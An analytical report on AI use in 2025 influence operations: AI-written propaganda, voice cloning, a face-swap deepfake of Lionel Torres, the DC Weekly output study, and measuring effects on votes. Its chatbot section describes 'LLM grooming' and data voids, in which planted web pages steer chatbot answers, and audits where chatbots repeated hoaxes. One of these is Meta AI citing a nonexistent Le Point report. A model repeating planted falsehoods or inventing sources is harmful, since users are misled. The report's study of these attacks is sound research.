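| Instructions to an image generator left in a file name | Site icons of Falsos Amigos | A model made the picture |
| Large numbers of articles within a very short time | Falsos Amigos | Automation, possibly without generative AI |
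| Poor translations with scraps of the original text | Paperwall, another Chinese network | Automated copying and translation |
| Comments with similar themes | Fake TikTok accounts in Moldova | A common script or a common model |
| Speech that does not match the speaker's lips | The video about Brigitte Macron | Someone altered the picture or the sound |
| A high score from a detection tool | Pictures of riots in Berlin and Paris | Probable use of AI, depending on how often the tool errs |

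It can be hard to tell whether an operation used AI, as with the Paperwall network. The EEAS discusses Paperwall in its chapter on the Chinese use of AI, but says there is no clear evidence that the operators used language models for translation. Older translation software could have produced the same clumsy articles. It is unclear whether analysts counted such a case among the 147.

Several of the strongest signs of AI use are mistakes, such as instructions accidentally left in a published article. An operator who deletes them removes the best proof that AI wrote the text. Careless operators are therefore overrepresented in the count, which could fall in a future year just because operators had become more careful. The 147 incidents probably omit some AI use in 2025, even if they also include some cases that did not involve AI.

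### Articles, comments and translations

AI-generated text costs the least to produce and is the hardest to recognise. CopyCop's operators used AI to reword press articles for their fake news sites. They sometimes left their instructions to the model in a headline or article, according to *Cheap Tricks*, a study by Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) for Graphika, a company that analyses online networks.

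Comments are short, so a single one offers little to analyse. After OpenAI exposed Sneer Review's AI-written comments in June 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy saw X accounts use the same method to support and attack China, and to promote Russia, the Iranian opposition and India's ruling party. These campaigns returned every week, sometimes reusing the same comments.

The two researchers infer that a company was probably using AI to serve several clients at once, which explains the contradictions better than a single government's policy would. But other operators can copy the use of AI-written comments, so the resemblance does not prove that all the accounts belonged to Sneer Review.

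AI translation lets a network add a language without hiring someone who speaks it. CopyCop's operators created fake fact-checking organisations that published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. The operators of Falsos Amigos used AI to disguise articles by CGTN, China's state-controlled international broadcaster. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe 11 web domains and 16 social media accounts that carried summaries and translations of them in languages including English, French, Spanish and Vietnamese.

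The sites presented the rewritten articles as their own, apparently to make state media look like independent local reporting. But the work was careless. The summaries were flowery and full of emojis, and some pictures still had CGTN's logo on them. The EEAS also found that the network's main domain was registered to a company set up by Chinese state broadcasters.

Paperwall grew even faster, apparently without needing a language model. It added 108 domains aimed at 40 new countries, with content in 15 new languages. Much of that content came from Russian sources, and the operators often republished it within hours. So not all growth in multilingual propaganda is due to generative AI.

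### Voices, videos and pictures

Before 2025, operators had used generic synthetic voice-overs, which can hide a narrator's accent but do not make a claim more authoritative. In 2025, according to the EEAS, the makers of Overload's and Storm-1516's videos moved on to cloning the voices of particular people, so that a false claim seemed to come from someone whose opinion mattered.

Overload's operators often impersonated experts. ISD's *Stolen voices* describes how they cloned experts' voices, forged newspaper headlines and manipulated images. ISD found at least 135 items from the network on X in the first three months of 2025.

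CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* reports that the network's operators had used the identities of more than 180 people and institutions, not only experts, since September 2024. It summarises a study that the Finnish company published with the non-profit organisation Reset Tech. The figure of more than 180 also includes forged logos and branding, so it is not a count of cloned voices.

AI-generated videos also shifted from showing invented people to showing real ones. In 2023, Spamouflage's accounts promoted videos with AI-generated news presenters. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy say these were almost certainly made with a commercial tool from the British company Synthesia. By 2025, the network was using AI to impersonate real Chinese dissidents.

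During the Moldovan campaign, accounts linked to Operation Undercut spread AI-enhanced videos and AI-generated cartoons that presented Maia Sandu and her party as corrupt. The cartoons were not deepfakes, because they did not pretend to be real recordings. The manipulation was in their false claims and in the fake accounts that spread them.

Overload used still images as false evidence, including some that supposedly showed Muslim migrants rioting and starting fires in Berlin and Paris. *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools to Fuel a 'Content Explosion'* (2025), an article in the technology magazine WIRED, reports that the researchers ran these images through an image analysis tool called SightEngine. It gave a 99% likelihood that they came from Flux AI, an image generator made by the German company Black Forest Labs. That figure is the tool's own estimate and does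 not show how often it is right about such pictures. Checking whether the riots had happened was easier.

Overload's operators email their fakes to newsrooms and fact-checkers and ask them to investigate. CheckFirst had recorded more than 700 such messages since September 2024. *AI-powered propaganda*, an analysis by disinformation researchers at Debunk.org, found that about 83% of the media in the messages they received was manipulated, and that AI-generated images formed the largest group. The operators chose what to send to fact-checkers, so this sample may differ from what they showed the public.

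The operators of Falsos Amigos also used the image generator DALL-E to make logos and site icons, which readers are not meant to examine closely. One site's code still contained a prompt for a "vibrant and sleek logo design for a news website". Sites with different logos look more independent of one another than sites with none.

### Did AI also do the posting?

There is less evidence that AI was used for distribution. The EEAS includes networks of bots and fake personas in its account of AI-powered distribution. AI can write a bot's posts or produce its profile picture, but ordinary scheduling software can publish the posts, and bots were common long before language models. Many accounts posting the same article at the same moment shows only that someone has automated the posting.

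By November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had found no compelling evidence of a campaign run by a system as advanced as the one described in files from the Chinese company GoLaxy. In the cases they examined, operators mainly used AI to make websites, scripts and large amounts of low-quality content.

### The Lionel Torres video

In early February 2025, a video on X appeared to show Lionel Torres accusing Brigitte Macron of sexually abusing him when he was 12 and she was his teacher at a school in Strasbourg. Torres is a real 50-year-old civil servant who lives near Lyon, and Macron did teach him. He told Huet and colleagues, who investigated the video for NewsGuard, that he had never recorded it or made any such accusation.

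The makers combined real yearbook pictures with video of a man who had Torres's features. Huet and colleagues think they used a face swap, in which software replaces a person's face in existing footage with someone else's. Torres guessed that the makers had taken his photograph and "reproduced it on a 3D model or something". Nobody has published the original footage, so the exact method remains an inference.

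Three flaws showed that the video was fake. The man's movements were unnatural and inconsistent, his words clearly did not match his lip movements, and he spoke with a heavy Slavic accent, although the real Torres is a French civil servant. The accent was the easiest flaw for French viewers to notice, and noticing it required no knowledge of AI. The operators had used AI to change the man's face, but the accent suggests that they kept the voice of a hired speaker who was not a native French speaker.

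AI therefore did only part of the work, because someone still had to find a suitable former pupil, collect details about him, write the accusation and probably perform it. According to Huet and colleagues, Storm-1516's operators take such details from yearbooks and alumni networks. The face swap let them give a performer the face of a former pupil whose biography viewers could check.

Operators who use a real person also risk that he will deny the story. An invented witness avoids that risk but is harder to confirm. Torres easily identified the video as a fake and pointed out that he was its victim.

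The operators had taken less care with the similar video about Tim Walz in 2024. Matthew Metro, the supposed victim, told *The Washington Post* that he had never met Walz. The video accusing Robert Habeck may not have used AI at all. An actor can make the same accusation without AI, but needs it to appear with another man's face.

### What AI changed at a fake newspaper

DC Weekly is the best evidence of what happens when a propaganda site adopts AI, because it operated before and after doing so. The site posed as a Washington newspaper with invented journalists. It helped spread the false story about Zelensky's yachts, but most of its articles were filler.

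*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, taken from a nearly complete record of the site before its exposure that December. Until 20 September, the operators copied articles word for word, largely from the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit and from RT, and at most replaced the source's name with their own. From that date, the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere on the same day. One of the first articles with new wording contained a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

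After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in the busier months before output slumped. The slump covered the two months just before the switch, and measuring from it would have made the increase look larger.

AI most likely increased output by giving the operators more usable material. It could have saved them little time, because copying and pasting an article was already quick. Before they switched to AI, they needed articles that already had the right slant, and only a few highly partisan sites published them. Afterwards, they could take a Fox News report, or a Russian article that needed translating, and have the model add the slant. Leaked notes show that the operators asked for articles that favoured Republicans and Trump, or that were cynical about the American government and NATO.

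They also used AI to score articles for importance and explain the scores. For example, a report on alleged abuses at the American tax authority received 75. Wack and colleagues presume that the scores helped determine what the site published, either automatically or as advice to a person.

The study also measured the range of subjects. The researchers used a statistical model that sorts words into topics and estimates how much of each article belongs to each of 28 topics. They then calculated the entropy of each article:

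H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. Entropy is zero if an article covers only one topic, and it rises as its content spreads over more topics. The average rose 55%, from 0.29 before the switch to 0.45 afterwards. With natural logarithms, these values correspond to about 1.3 and 1.6 equally weighted topics per article. The average also rose when the researchers used any other number of topics from 4 to 48.

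Wack and colleagues conclude that the site covered a more diverse range of subjects. The wider choice of sources is better evidence for this than their entropy measure, which does not quite show it because it measures how mixed each article was on average. A site with 28 articles, each on a different topic, would have an average entropy of zero despite its very broad coverage.

A separate test shows that the articles' emphasis changed. The researchers had another model rate from 0 to 1 how well a description fitted each article. Between June and October 2023, the average score for mentioning guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69 and for crime from 0.61 to 0.83, while the score for American domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October could have caused some of this, but the scores for guns and crime still rose when the researchers allowed for articles about Israel and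 Ukraine. They could not tell whether the operators intended the change.

The study's main weakness is that it covers only one site. The operators might have hired staff or received more money in the same week, and no similar site without AI was available for comparison. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other internal changes could have contributed. The leaked notes make AI a convincing part of the explanation, but the figure of 2.4 measures the total change after the site adopted AI, which may be larger or smaller than the effect of AI itself. A survey experiment in the same study suggests that the articles did not become less persuasive as output grew.

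### How much more did Overload's operators produce?

CheckFirst and Reset Tech tracked a network that makes mostly pictures and videos. They counted 230 items between July 2023 and June 2024 and 587 in a later eight-month period, according to a WIRED article that Reader Supported News republished. The monthly average rose nearly fourfold, from about 19 to about 73. The operators used AI tools to make most of the later items.

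These figures are weaker evidence of AI's effect than the study of DC Weekly, because we don't know when the operators adopted AI. "Most" could mean anything from just over half of the 587 items to nearly all of them. If it was just over half, the operators produced as many as 293 items without AI, or about 37 a month, which is nearly twice their total monthly output before. More staff or money would then have to explain part of the growth. If nearly all the items involved AI, the tools could explain much more of it.

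The number of items may also have risen faster than the number of stories. The researchers describe a tactic they call "content amalgamation", in which the operators use AI to make several pieces that push the same story. A claim that once appeared in a single video might now also come with a forged headline and a picture, each counted as a separate item.

Two other counts support this general scale. ISD counted 135 items on X alone in early 2025, or 45 a month, and the EEAS estimated more than 700 videos for the year, or about 58 a month. The three counts cover different platforms and types of content, so they should not match exactly.

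Lower costs can also bring in new operators. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at the disinformation-detection company Alethea, said in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI had made it possible for many more firms to sell disinformation services. Alethea benefits from concern about disinformation, but the use of free and commercial tools in these cases supports his point.

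### Why was so much of the content poor?

Kallas writes in the EEAS report that AI is "fully embedded" in Russian and Chinese operations. The report also says that much of the AI-generated material of 2025 was low quality. Both can be true, because operators can use AI throughout their work and still produce poor material.

An operation can use AI at every stage and still publish bad videos. People who spend a week making a video by hand have good reason to correct the lip movements, but people who can generate one in minutes may gain more from making another. The EEAS describes the aim as "not precision but presence", meaning a constant supply of messages, often without a clearly defined audience.

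The quality of AI output hardly matters for some uses. DC Weekly's filler articles only had to make the site look busy to visitors who came for one false story, and a profile picture only has to look real at a glance. But the Torres video depended on viewers believing they were watching a particular man, so the mismatched lip movements and the accent seriously weakened it.

The phrase "fully embedded" is harder to reconcile with the EEAS's own figure of 27%. Some incidents do not need AI, such as a false statement by Russia's foreign intelligence service. Others may come from operations that regularly use AI but did not use it for that particular fake. Analysts must also have missed some AI-generated text. "Widely used" would fit the evidence better, and the foreword's claim that AI-generated images and videos have become "the new norm" goes beyond the incident data.

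Sadek and Fulde-Hardy also conclude that quality remained poor. In January 2023, researchers from Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory had predicted that language models would bring in more operators, allow larger campaigns and make propaganda more credible and harder to discover. By late 2025, campaigns were faster and larger, but they still had poor grammar, stiff presenters and websites built from the same templates.

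This finding is biased because researchers can judge only the operations they have found. An AI-written article without mistakes, on a site with no suspicious registration, would probably not appear in either the EEAS's data or Graphika's case studies. The known examples show that many operators accepted poor work, but others may have produced better work that went undetected.

The EEAS cites no experiment to support its view that average viewers could easily tell that AI videos from Storm-1516 and Overload were fake. Analysts who study such videos every day know which flaws to look for, but someone who sees one for a few seconds on a phone may not.

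## Did the false stories get into chatbot answers?

In 2025, chatbots repeated invented stories about Emmanuel Macron, Volodymyr Zelensky and the speaker of Moldova's parliament, and sometimes cited the websites that had spread them. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether anyone planned it.

LLM grooming means flooding the web with text so that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, absorb or cite it. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, used the term in February 2025 to describe what Portal Kombat seemed to be doing. A few weeks earlier, John Mark Dougan, the American linked to Storm-1516's fake news sites, had told a round table in Moscow that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI", according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*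 (2025).

### Two routes into an answer

Planted text can reach a chatbot's answers through the model's training data. A model learns by adjusting its internal settings to predict what comes next in a huge collection of text. If thousands of pages contain the same false sentence, the model may become more likely to produce it, without any source for the user to check. This route is slow because text published after training has no effect until the developer trains the model again. Planted text can also enter training data indirectly, through Wikipedia. Many developers train their models on Wikipedia, and DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia contributors had cited Portal Kombat's sites.

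Live web search is the faster way for false stories to get into chatbot answers. The chatbot sends a query to a search engine and writes an answer from the text of the pages it finds. A fake can therefore appear in answers soon after publication, and can disappear once the search engine drops the page.

With live search, chatbots also began looking up recent news they had once refused to discuss, and they sometimes found and repeated false stories. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compared ten chatbots' answers in August 2024 and August 2025. The share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, while the share of answers repeating a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. The share refuting the claim must therefore have risen from 51% to 65%.

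The doubling depends partly on the choice of month. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) had put the rate at 20% one month earlier, only slightly higher than in August 2024. The August 2025 audit used only ten claims, each accounting for a tenth of the answers, so two unusually convincing claims could explain much of the increase.

### Why are little-covered topics the most exposed?

Researchers use the term "data void" for a subject on which a search finds little or no reliable information. Many news outlets have examined whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, so a chatbot that looks this up will find reliable reports. But if a user asks whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, the closest matches may be the pages where this false claim originated.

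*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which chatbots were asked three general questions and a set of narrow ones about particular claims. The chatbots cited sites in the Portal Kombat network in 34 answers, all of them to the narrow questions.

No reporter covers an event that did not happen, so a fabricated scandal has no reliable coverage until fact-checkers publish something. *How do I spot errors in AI chatbots?*, a DW fact check (Walter and Muros, 2025), says that chatbots are more likely to fail while a false report is new. Storm-1516's stories suit these conditions well because they usually involve an obscure witness with an unusual name, and refuting them can mean finding that person.

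### A hoax about Macron, from YouTube to Le Chat

On 28 March 2025, a YouTube video showed a man presented as Réaulf Fleming, an AIDS activist from the Caribbean. He said that his brother Dimitri had once had sex with Emmanuel Macron and had died of AIDS.

The story used two real people, Fleming and Dimitri, who had met Macron on the French island of Saint-Martin in September 2018 and posed for photographs with him. But Dimitri is Fleming's cousin, and Huet and colleagues found no evidence that the man in the video was Fleming or that Dimitri had had a relationship with the president. The Senegalese AIDS organisation that supposedly employed Fleming had never heard of him.

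The African news sites SeneNews and ActuCameroun published the claim, and Portal Kombat's sites then repeated it by 1 April. Within four days, anyone searching for the two men's names could find what looked like several independent reports.

In April, Huet and colleagues asked 11 chatbots whether Fleming had said that his brother had an affair with Macron and died of AIDS. Five repeated the claim as fact, and six rejected it. Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, answered "Yes" and added that Dimitri's promiscuity had led to his infection.

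The story almost certainly reached the chatbots through live search. It was at most a month old, probably too recent for their training data, and some answers cited the two African sites. Huet and colleagues do not report any answers citing Portal Kombat, so Storm-1516's usual practice of placing stories with foreign news outlets may have been enough to get this one into the chatbots' answers.

The wording of the question also helped the hoax. The question was about what Fleming had said, not whether the affair had happened, so a chatbot could answer yes based on two news reports about the video. A single question is also a small test, because a chatbot's answers can vary. When Alyukov and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash the same questions several times, its answers differed on whether they supported the false claim in 17% of comparisons.

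### Why do the measurements differ so much?

The widely quoted figure that chatbots repeat Russian falsehoods a third of the time comes from NewsGuard's March 2025 audit. Alyukov and colleagues found a far lower rate the following month. ISD's *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) instead measured how often chatbots cited sources that analysts attribute to the Russian state.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues | Maristany de las Casas |
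|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | ChatGPT-4o, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Grok, Le Chat, Meta AI, Perplexity, Pi, You.com | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2 | ChatGPT, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini, Grok |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each in a neutral, a leading and a malicious form | 13 yes-or-no questions, each put to every chatbot eight times | 15 questions about the war in Ukraine: neutral, biased and malicious |
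| Languages | English in the published examples | English | English, French, German, Italian, Spanish |
| Answers | 450 | 416 | 300 |
| Repeated a false claim | 33.6% | 5% | Not measured |
| Cited Russian state-attributed sources | No total | No total | 18% |
| Linked to Portal Kombat | 56 answers (12%) | 34 answers (8%) | Two links in all |

NewsGuard and Alyukov's team differ nearly sevenfold on how often chatbots repeated a false claim, but much less on how often the chatbots linked to Portal Kombat. They therefore disagree mainly about what the chatbots did with the material after finding it. The ISD test found hardly any Portal Kombat links, probably because its questions covered widely reported subjects such as peace talks and refugees.

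The wording of the questions explains part of the gap. A neutral question asks whether a claim is true, a leading one assumes that it is, and a malicious one tries to make the chatbot produce propaganda. NewsGuard told DW that neutral and leading questions had produced a wrong answer in about 16% of cases. This implies that malicious questions succeeded more than half the time, though the exact rate depends on what the 16% measures. If it is a share of the 300 answers to neutral and leading questions, malicious ones succeeded about 69% of the time. If it is a share of all 450 answers, the rate is 24% for neutral and leading questions and 53% for malicious ones.

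The phrasing of a question can affect a chatbot's answer. NewsGuard asked *why* Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, and six of ten chatbots accepted the false premise. Alyukov and colleagues asked *whether* he had banned it and requested a yes or no before the explanation, which made it easy for the chatbot to reject the claim. Similarly, ISD found that chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones.

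Wording explains only part of the difference between the two audits. NewsGuard also asked a plain question, whether fighters of the Ukrainian Azov unit had burned an effigy of Trump, and four of ten chatbots wrongly said they had. Alyukov and colleagues asked the same question nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard published its findings. By then the chatbots could probably find articles calling the video a fake, so NewsGuard's audit may have helped lower the rate of false answers in the later one.

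The scoring also differed. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated the claim with a warning to be cautious. Alyukov and colleagues object that this treats flagging a claim the same as endorsing it, and that NewsGuard published neither its full list of questions nor its coding rules. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells AI companies a service to protect their models from foreign influence operations.

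The average in the other study was low, but the products differed widely. Copilot cited Portal Kombat in 28 of its 104 answers and Grok-2 cited it six times, while ChatGPT-4o and Gemini never did. Gemini still gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Only four answers in the study used Portal Kombat links to support a falsehood. The chatbots may have taken the remaining false claims from other pages, learned them in training or made them up.

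Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain their results better than grooming does. If grooming worked, they argue, Portal Kombat would turn up in answers to all kinds of questions. They also argue that if its operators wanted to exploit voids, they would concentrate on obscure topics instead of republishing everything. But the two explanations are more compatible than the researchers suggest. A network that republishes everything also covers obscure topics, and planted text is most likely to succeed where nothing competes with it. Riddle, an online journal about Russia, also says the study does not contradict the trend NewsGuard identified.

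### Answers in French, German and Romanian

In early 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in seven languages. The chatbots failed in 34% of cases in French, 43% in both German and English, and 55% in Russian, the worst result. These rates count refusals as failures. According to Walter and Muros, the chatbots confirmed a false claim in just over a quarter of all 2,100 answers, and not all the claims were pro-Russian.

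ISD found that language made less difference. Chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in nine of 60 answers in French, nine in German and 12 each in Spanish and Italian. Such material can get past a list of banned outlets when another website reposts it. When ISD asked ChatGPT in German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, it cited an English-language RT article reposted by an Azerbaijani website. It cited the same page when asked in Italian and Spanish.

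Le Chat repeated false claims about France and the Macrons 58% of the time in English but 31% in French, according to a *Les Echos* report cited in *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?* (Desmarais, 2025). French media cover French politics in far more detail than foreign outlets do, so a search in French is more likely to find a correction.

None of these tests includes results for questions in Romanian, the main language of Moldova. The closest evidence concerns a fake report about Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament. It imitated the Romanian news outlet Digi24 and used an AI-generated version of Grosu's voice to make him compare Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". Desmarais reports that in August 2025, the month before the election, six of ten chatbots repeated this as fact: Claude, Copilot, Le Chat, Meta's chatbot, Perplexity and Pi. Several linked to Portal Kombat's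 sites. A Moldovan asking in Romanian might have found better local reporting or more copies of the fake, but nobody seems to have checked.

### How did newer chatbots do in 2026?

Chatbots still repeated false claims in 2026, though the rate continued to depend heavily on the test. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that in January, 11 chatbots, including one running ChatGPT-5.2, repeated false claims in more than 28% of answers. NewsGuard (2025) had found about the same rate, 28.5%, in June 2025, when the claims included some about Moldova's upcoming election.

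In April, NewsGuard tested Le Chat on ten claims about the war in Iran from Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources. Blachez (2026) reports that Le Chat repeated them 50% of the time in English and 57% in French. Each language had 30 questions, so the difference is two answers. Some of the claims were about France and Germany, including an invented typhus outbreak on the French aircraft carrier *Charles de Gaulle*. One leading question was whether Friedrich Merz had bought a Boeing to use as a bunker-busting plane, according to *Mistral's Le Chat spreads Iran war disinformation* (The Decoder).

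Mistral's models also did poorly in a study that Euronews (2026) reported in June. All four versions scored below 40% at detecting Kremlin talking points, and at least 12 of their answers referred to sanctioned sources.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported a more favourable result. In July, the American broadcaster and NewsGuard asked ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI 30 English questions about 15 recent falsehoods. The chatbots refuted the claims about three-quarters of the time, compared with 48% in NewsGuard's March 2025 audit. Some of the improvement may be real, but the NPR test had no malicious questions and left out several chatbots that had done badly before, including Le Chat, Perplexity and Pi.

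One of its falsehoods, made in a video imitating the magazine *Le Point*, was that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. When asked about this, Meta AI attributed the claim to a *Le Point* report that did not exist. It did not mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, which earlier audits had not done. It counted a search engine as failing if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood. By that standard, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries shown above search results failed more often than either. Google's summaries refuted most of the claims, while Microsoft Bing's failed to refute most of them. AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often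 as search engines listed them.

All these rates measure how chatbots respond when someone asks about a known falsehood. Google objected that NPR's questions were rare and not representative of normal use, and Alyukov and colleagues also think users seldom see such answers in normal use. Only the AI companies have the data to check this.

### Is grooming an intention, an effect or both?

The evidence of intent is strongest for Dougan, because he described the aim himself. Lawfare, a website on law and security, distinguishes Portal Kombat's deliberate grooming of chatbots from the accidental effect of Storm-1516's laundered stories on them. Dougan's talk undermines that distinction, since he presented the laundering itself as a way to influence future AI. But he was promoting his work to Russian officials and had reason to exaggerate. Part of his talk was about training new models "from the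 Russian perspective", which is different from corrupting Western ones.

Dougan's words do not show what Portal Kombat's operators want. VIGINUM traced that network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, and nobody has published instructions from its managers about AI. NewsGuard nevertheless writes that it has "confirmed" a deliberate strategy. It cites the network's huge output, its few human readers and its use of techniques that raise pages in search results. These facts are consistent with grooming, but also with a contractor paid by the article or an attempt to reach people through Google. In the body of its report, the EEAS says only that it suspects Portal Kombat of grooming, while Kaja Kallas's foreword presents grooming by unnamed operators as a fact.

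The links cited in chatbot answers prove that Portal Kombat's articles have reached those answers through live search. No audit described here shows that training on the articles has changed a model. To test for this, researchers could compare two versions of a model, one trained with the network's articles and one without, or switch off web search and ask a model about claims that appear only on the network's sites. Maristany de las Casas writes that limited access to data makes it impossible to say whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

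State media may be able to influence models in other ways. NPR describes a study in *Nature* which found that models answered questions about China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English, with a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom. The researchers link the Chinese result to the government's control of the media, which affects far more of what people publish in a language than a few hundred little-read websites can.

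Developers can also keep known sites out of the training data. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the developers of TildeOpen, a multilingual model, removed Portal Kombat's domains along with others under EU sanctions. NewsGuard warns that the network keeps adding domains and that its false claims also appear elsewhere. Blocking all its sites would not have kept the Fleming story from chatbots that found it on SeneNews or ActuCameroun.

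## How many people did the content reach, and did it change votes or views?

Nobody has measured how many opinions or votes the campaigns of 2025 changed. The best-known figures measure how much the operators published or how often their posts appeared on screens. *Des cartes sans destination* (2026), a study of influence operations by the French think tank SKEMA Publika, defines influence as the difference between what people did and what they would probably have done without the operation.

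The table separates four measures that people often confuse. The first two rows use figures from a NewsGuard report by Huet and colleagues on five Storm-1516 stories about France.

| Measure | What it counts | Example | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Posts, articles and videos published | 38,877 posts | Hardly anyone may see them |
| Recorded views | Times a post appeared on a screen | 55.8 million views | Bots and repeat visits add views |
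| Organic engagement | Views, shares and comments by real people | Some Storm-1516 stories | Critics and fact-checkers also respond |
| Changed beliefs or votes | The difference from what would have happened anyway | Not measured | Many other things change minds |

### How bots inflate views

Suppose an operator posts a video and has 500 fake accounts open it ten times each. Unless the platform filters out these visits, the counter will show 5,000 views even if no real person has watched. The fake activity may also cause the platform's ranking system to rate the video as popular and place it in real users' feeds. Those users add genuine views, even if most of them scroll past.

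It is unclear how far bots distort published figures for reach and engagement, according to CREST's British study *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence*. The platforms could estimate this, but the EEAS says most large ones restrict the data outsiders would need to do the same.

Even a view by a real person is weak evidence of persuasion. The viewer may find the video ridiculous, have already believed the story, or be a journalist checking it.

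### Which networks reached real people?

The EEAS concludes that most operations, despite continued effort and investment, "fail to generate meaningful organic engagement". Doppelgänger's supporting accounts raised its posts' view counts but attracted no real interest. Content from Media Brands, the invented news outlets run by the Russian firm behind Doppelgänger, very occasionally drew a slight response, but nearly all of its recorded interactions were fake. The Chinese network Falsos Amigos had thousands of Facebook followers, but its posts received almost no reactions.

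Storm-1516 is the exception, as it did enter public debate. The EEAS says its content gets between 5,000 and 4 million views "on average". The top of that range is 800 times the bottom, so we can infer little from it about a typical item. In the same report, the EEAS cites Storm-1516's AI-generated videos as examples of content with limited engagement and low impact. Both descriptions can be right if only a few stories spread widely.

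The counts also depend on what researchers treat as one item. Huet and colleagues found that the false story that Emmanuel Macron had an affair with a man had 14.6 million views, far above the EEAS's upper limit. They added up the views of all the posts that spread the story, whereas the EEAS seems to have counted views of single items. Across all five stories about France, posts averaged about 1,400 views.

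About 3% of these posts came from accounts based in France. If the same share of the 55.8 million views came from France, that would be about 1.8 million views. NewsGuard did not report where the viewers were, and the real number could be much higher because users in France also see posts from abroad.

### What do the German and Moldovan results show?

Moldova's election result does not show whether the Russian campaign changed votes. The pro-EU governing party, PAS, kept its majority but lost eight seats. The campaign may have had no effect, it may have increased PAS's losses, or it may have helped PAS if news of Russian interference brought worried pro-EU voters to the polls.

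For PAS to lose its majority, roughly 60,000 of its voters, or nearly 4% of everyone who cast a valid vote, would have had to switch to opposition parties that won seats. An operation that moved 1% of voters would therefore have changed thousands of votes without changing who governed.

In Germany, Russian operators had supported the AfD, but the weak economy and the dispute over immigration could also explain its record result. They also favoured Sahra Wagenknecht's BSW, which fell fewer than 10,000 votes short of the 5% it needed to enter parliament. Because one favoured party gained and the other failed, the results alone do not show whether the operation worked. Even a tiny effect can matter, however, when a party is as close to the threshold as the BSW was.

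Much of the content was also in languages that few of the voters used, which makes a large effect on either result less likely.

### What study could measure an effect on votes?

To measure whether the fakes changed votes or views, researchers would need two groups of voters who were alike except that one had seen the fakes. A platform could create these groups by randomly hiding a network's posts from some users during a campaign, then survey both. Researchers ran a similar experiment before the 2020 American presidential election, removing political advertisements from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, report that the removal had no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates or several other outcomes.

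Such an experiment would have to be very large. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share of people who would vote for the party anyway, and d is the change researchers want to detect. The number 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of finding a real effect. For a party with half the vote and a change of one percentage point, n is about 39,000.

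That assumes everyone in one group would see the fakes. If only one person in ten did, a one-point effect on those people would average a tenth of a point across the group. The study would then need about 3.9 million people in each group, which is more than the population of Moldova. Researchers would need far fewer people if the platform told them which users were about to be shown a fake, and they randomised only those users.

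There is also an ethical problem, because the platform would knowingly leave the fakes visible to some voters. A less troubling method is to interview the same voters several times and compare their answers with platform records of what they saw. But people who see pro-Russian posts often follow accounts that share them, and may have been moving towards the AfD or the Patriotic Bloc anyway. So a difference between them and other voters would not show that the posts caused it.

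### Can propaganda persuade people who read it?

The most direct test used articles from DC Weekly, the fake Washington newspaper whose output grew after its operators adopted AI. Wack and colleagues randomly chose 20 of its articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the change and ten from after. They showed the articles to 880 American adults and asked how much they agreed with each article's main claim, on a scale from 1 to 5.

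Reading the articles raised agreement substantially compared with a baseline. The older articles were slightly more persuasive than the AI-assisted ones, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Readers found the website equally credible with either set of articles, and they were no less willing to share the AI-assisted ones.

The experiment shows that this kind of propaganda can persuade people who read it. But the participants had agreed to read the articles as part of a study, and Wack and colleagues do not report whether the effect lasted. Most of DC Weekly's articles were rewritten news, so participants could agree with one without believing a fabrication. The experiment, which used 20 articles, did not test whether readers would believe invented scandals such as the story about Zelensky's yachts.

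### How persuasive are chatbots?

AI can also argue with people directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main task, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again.

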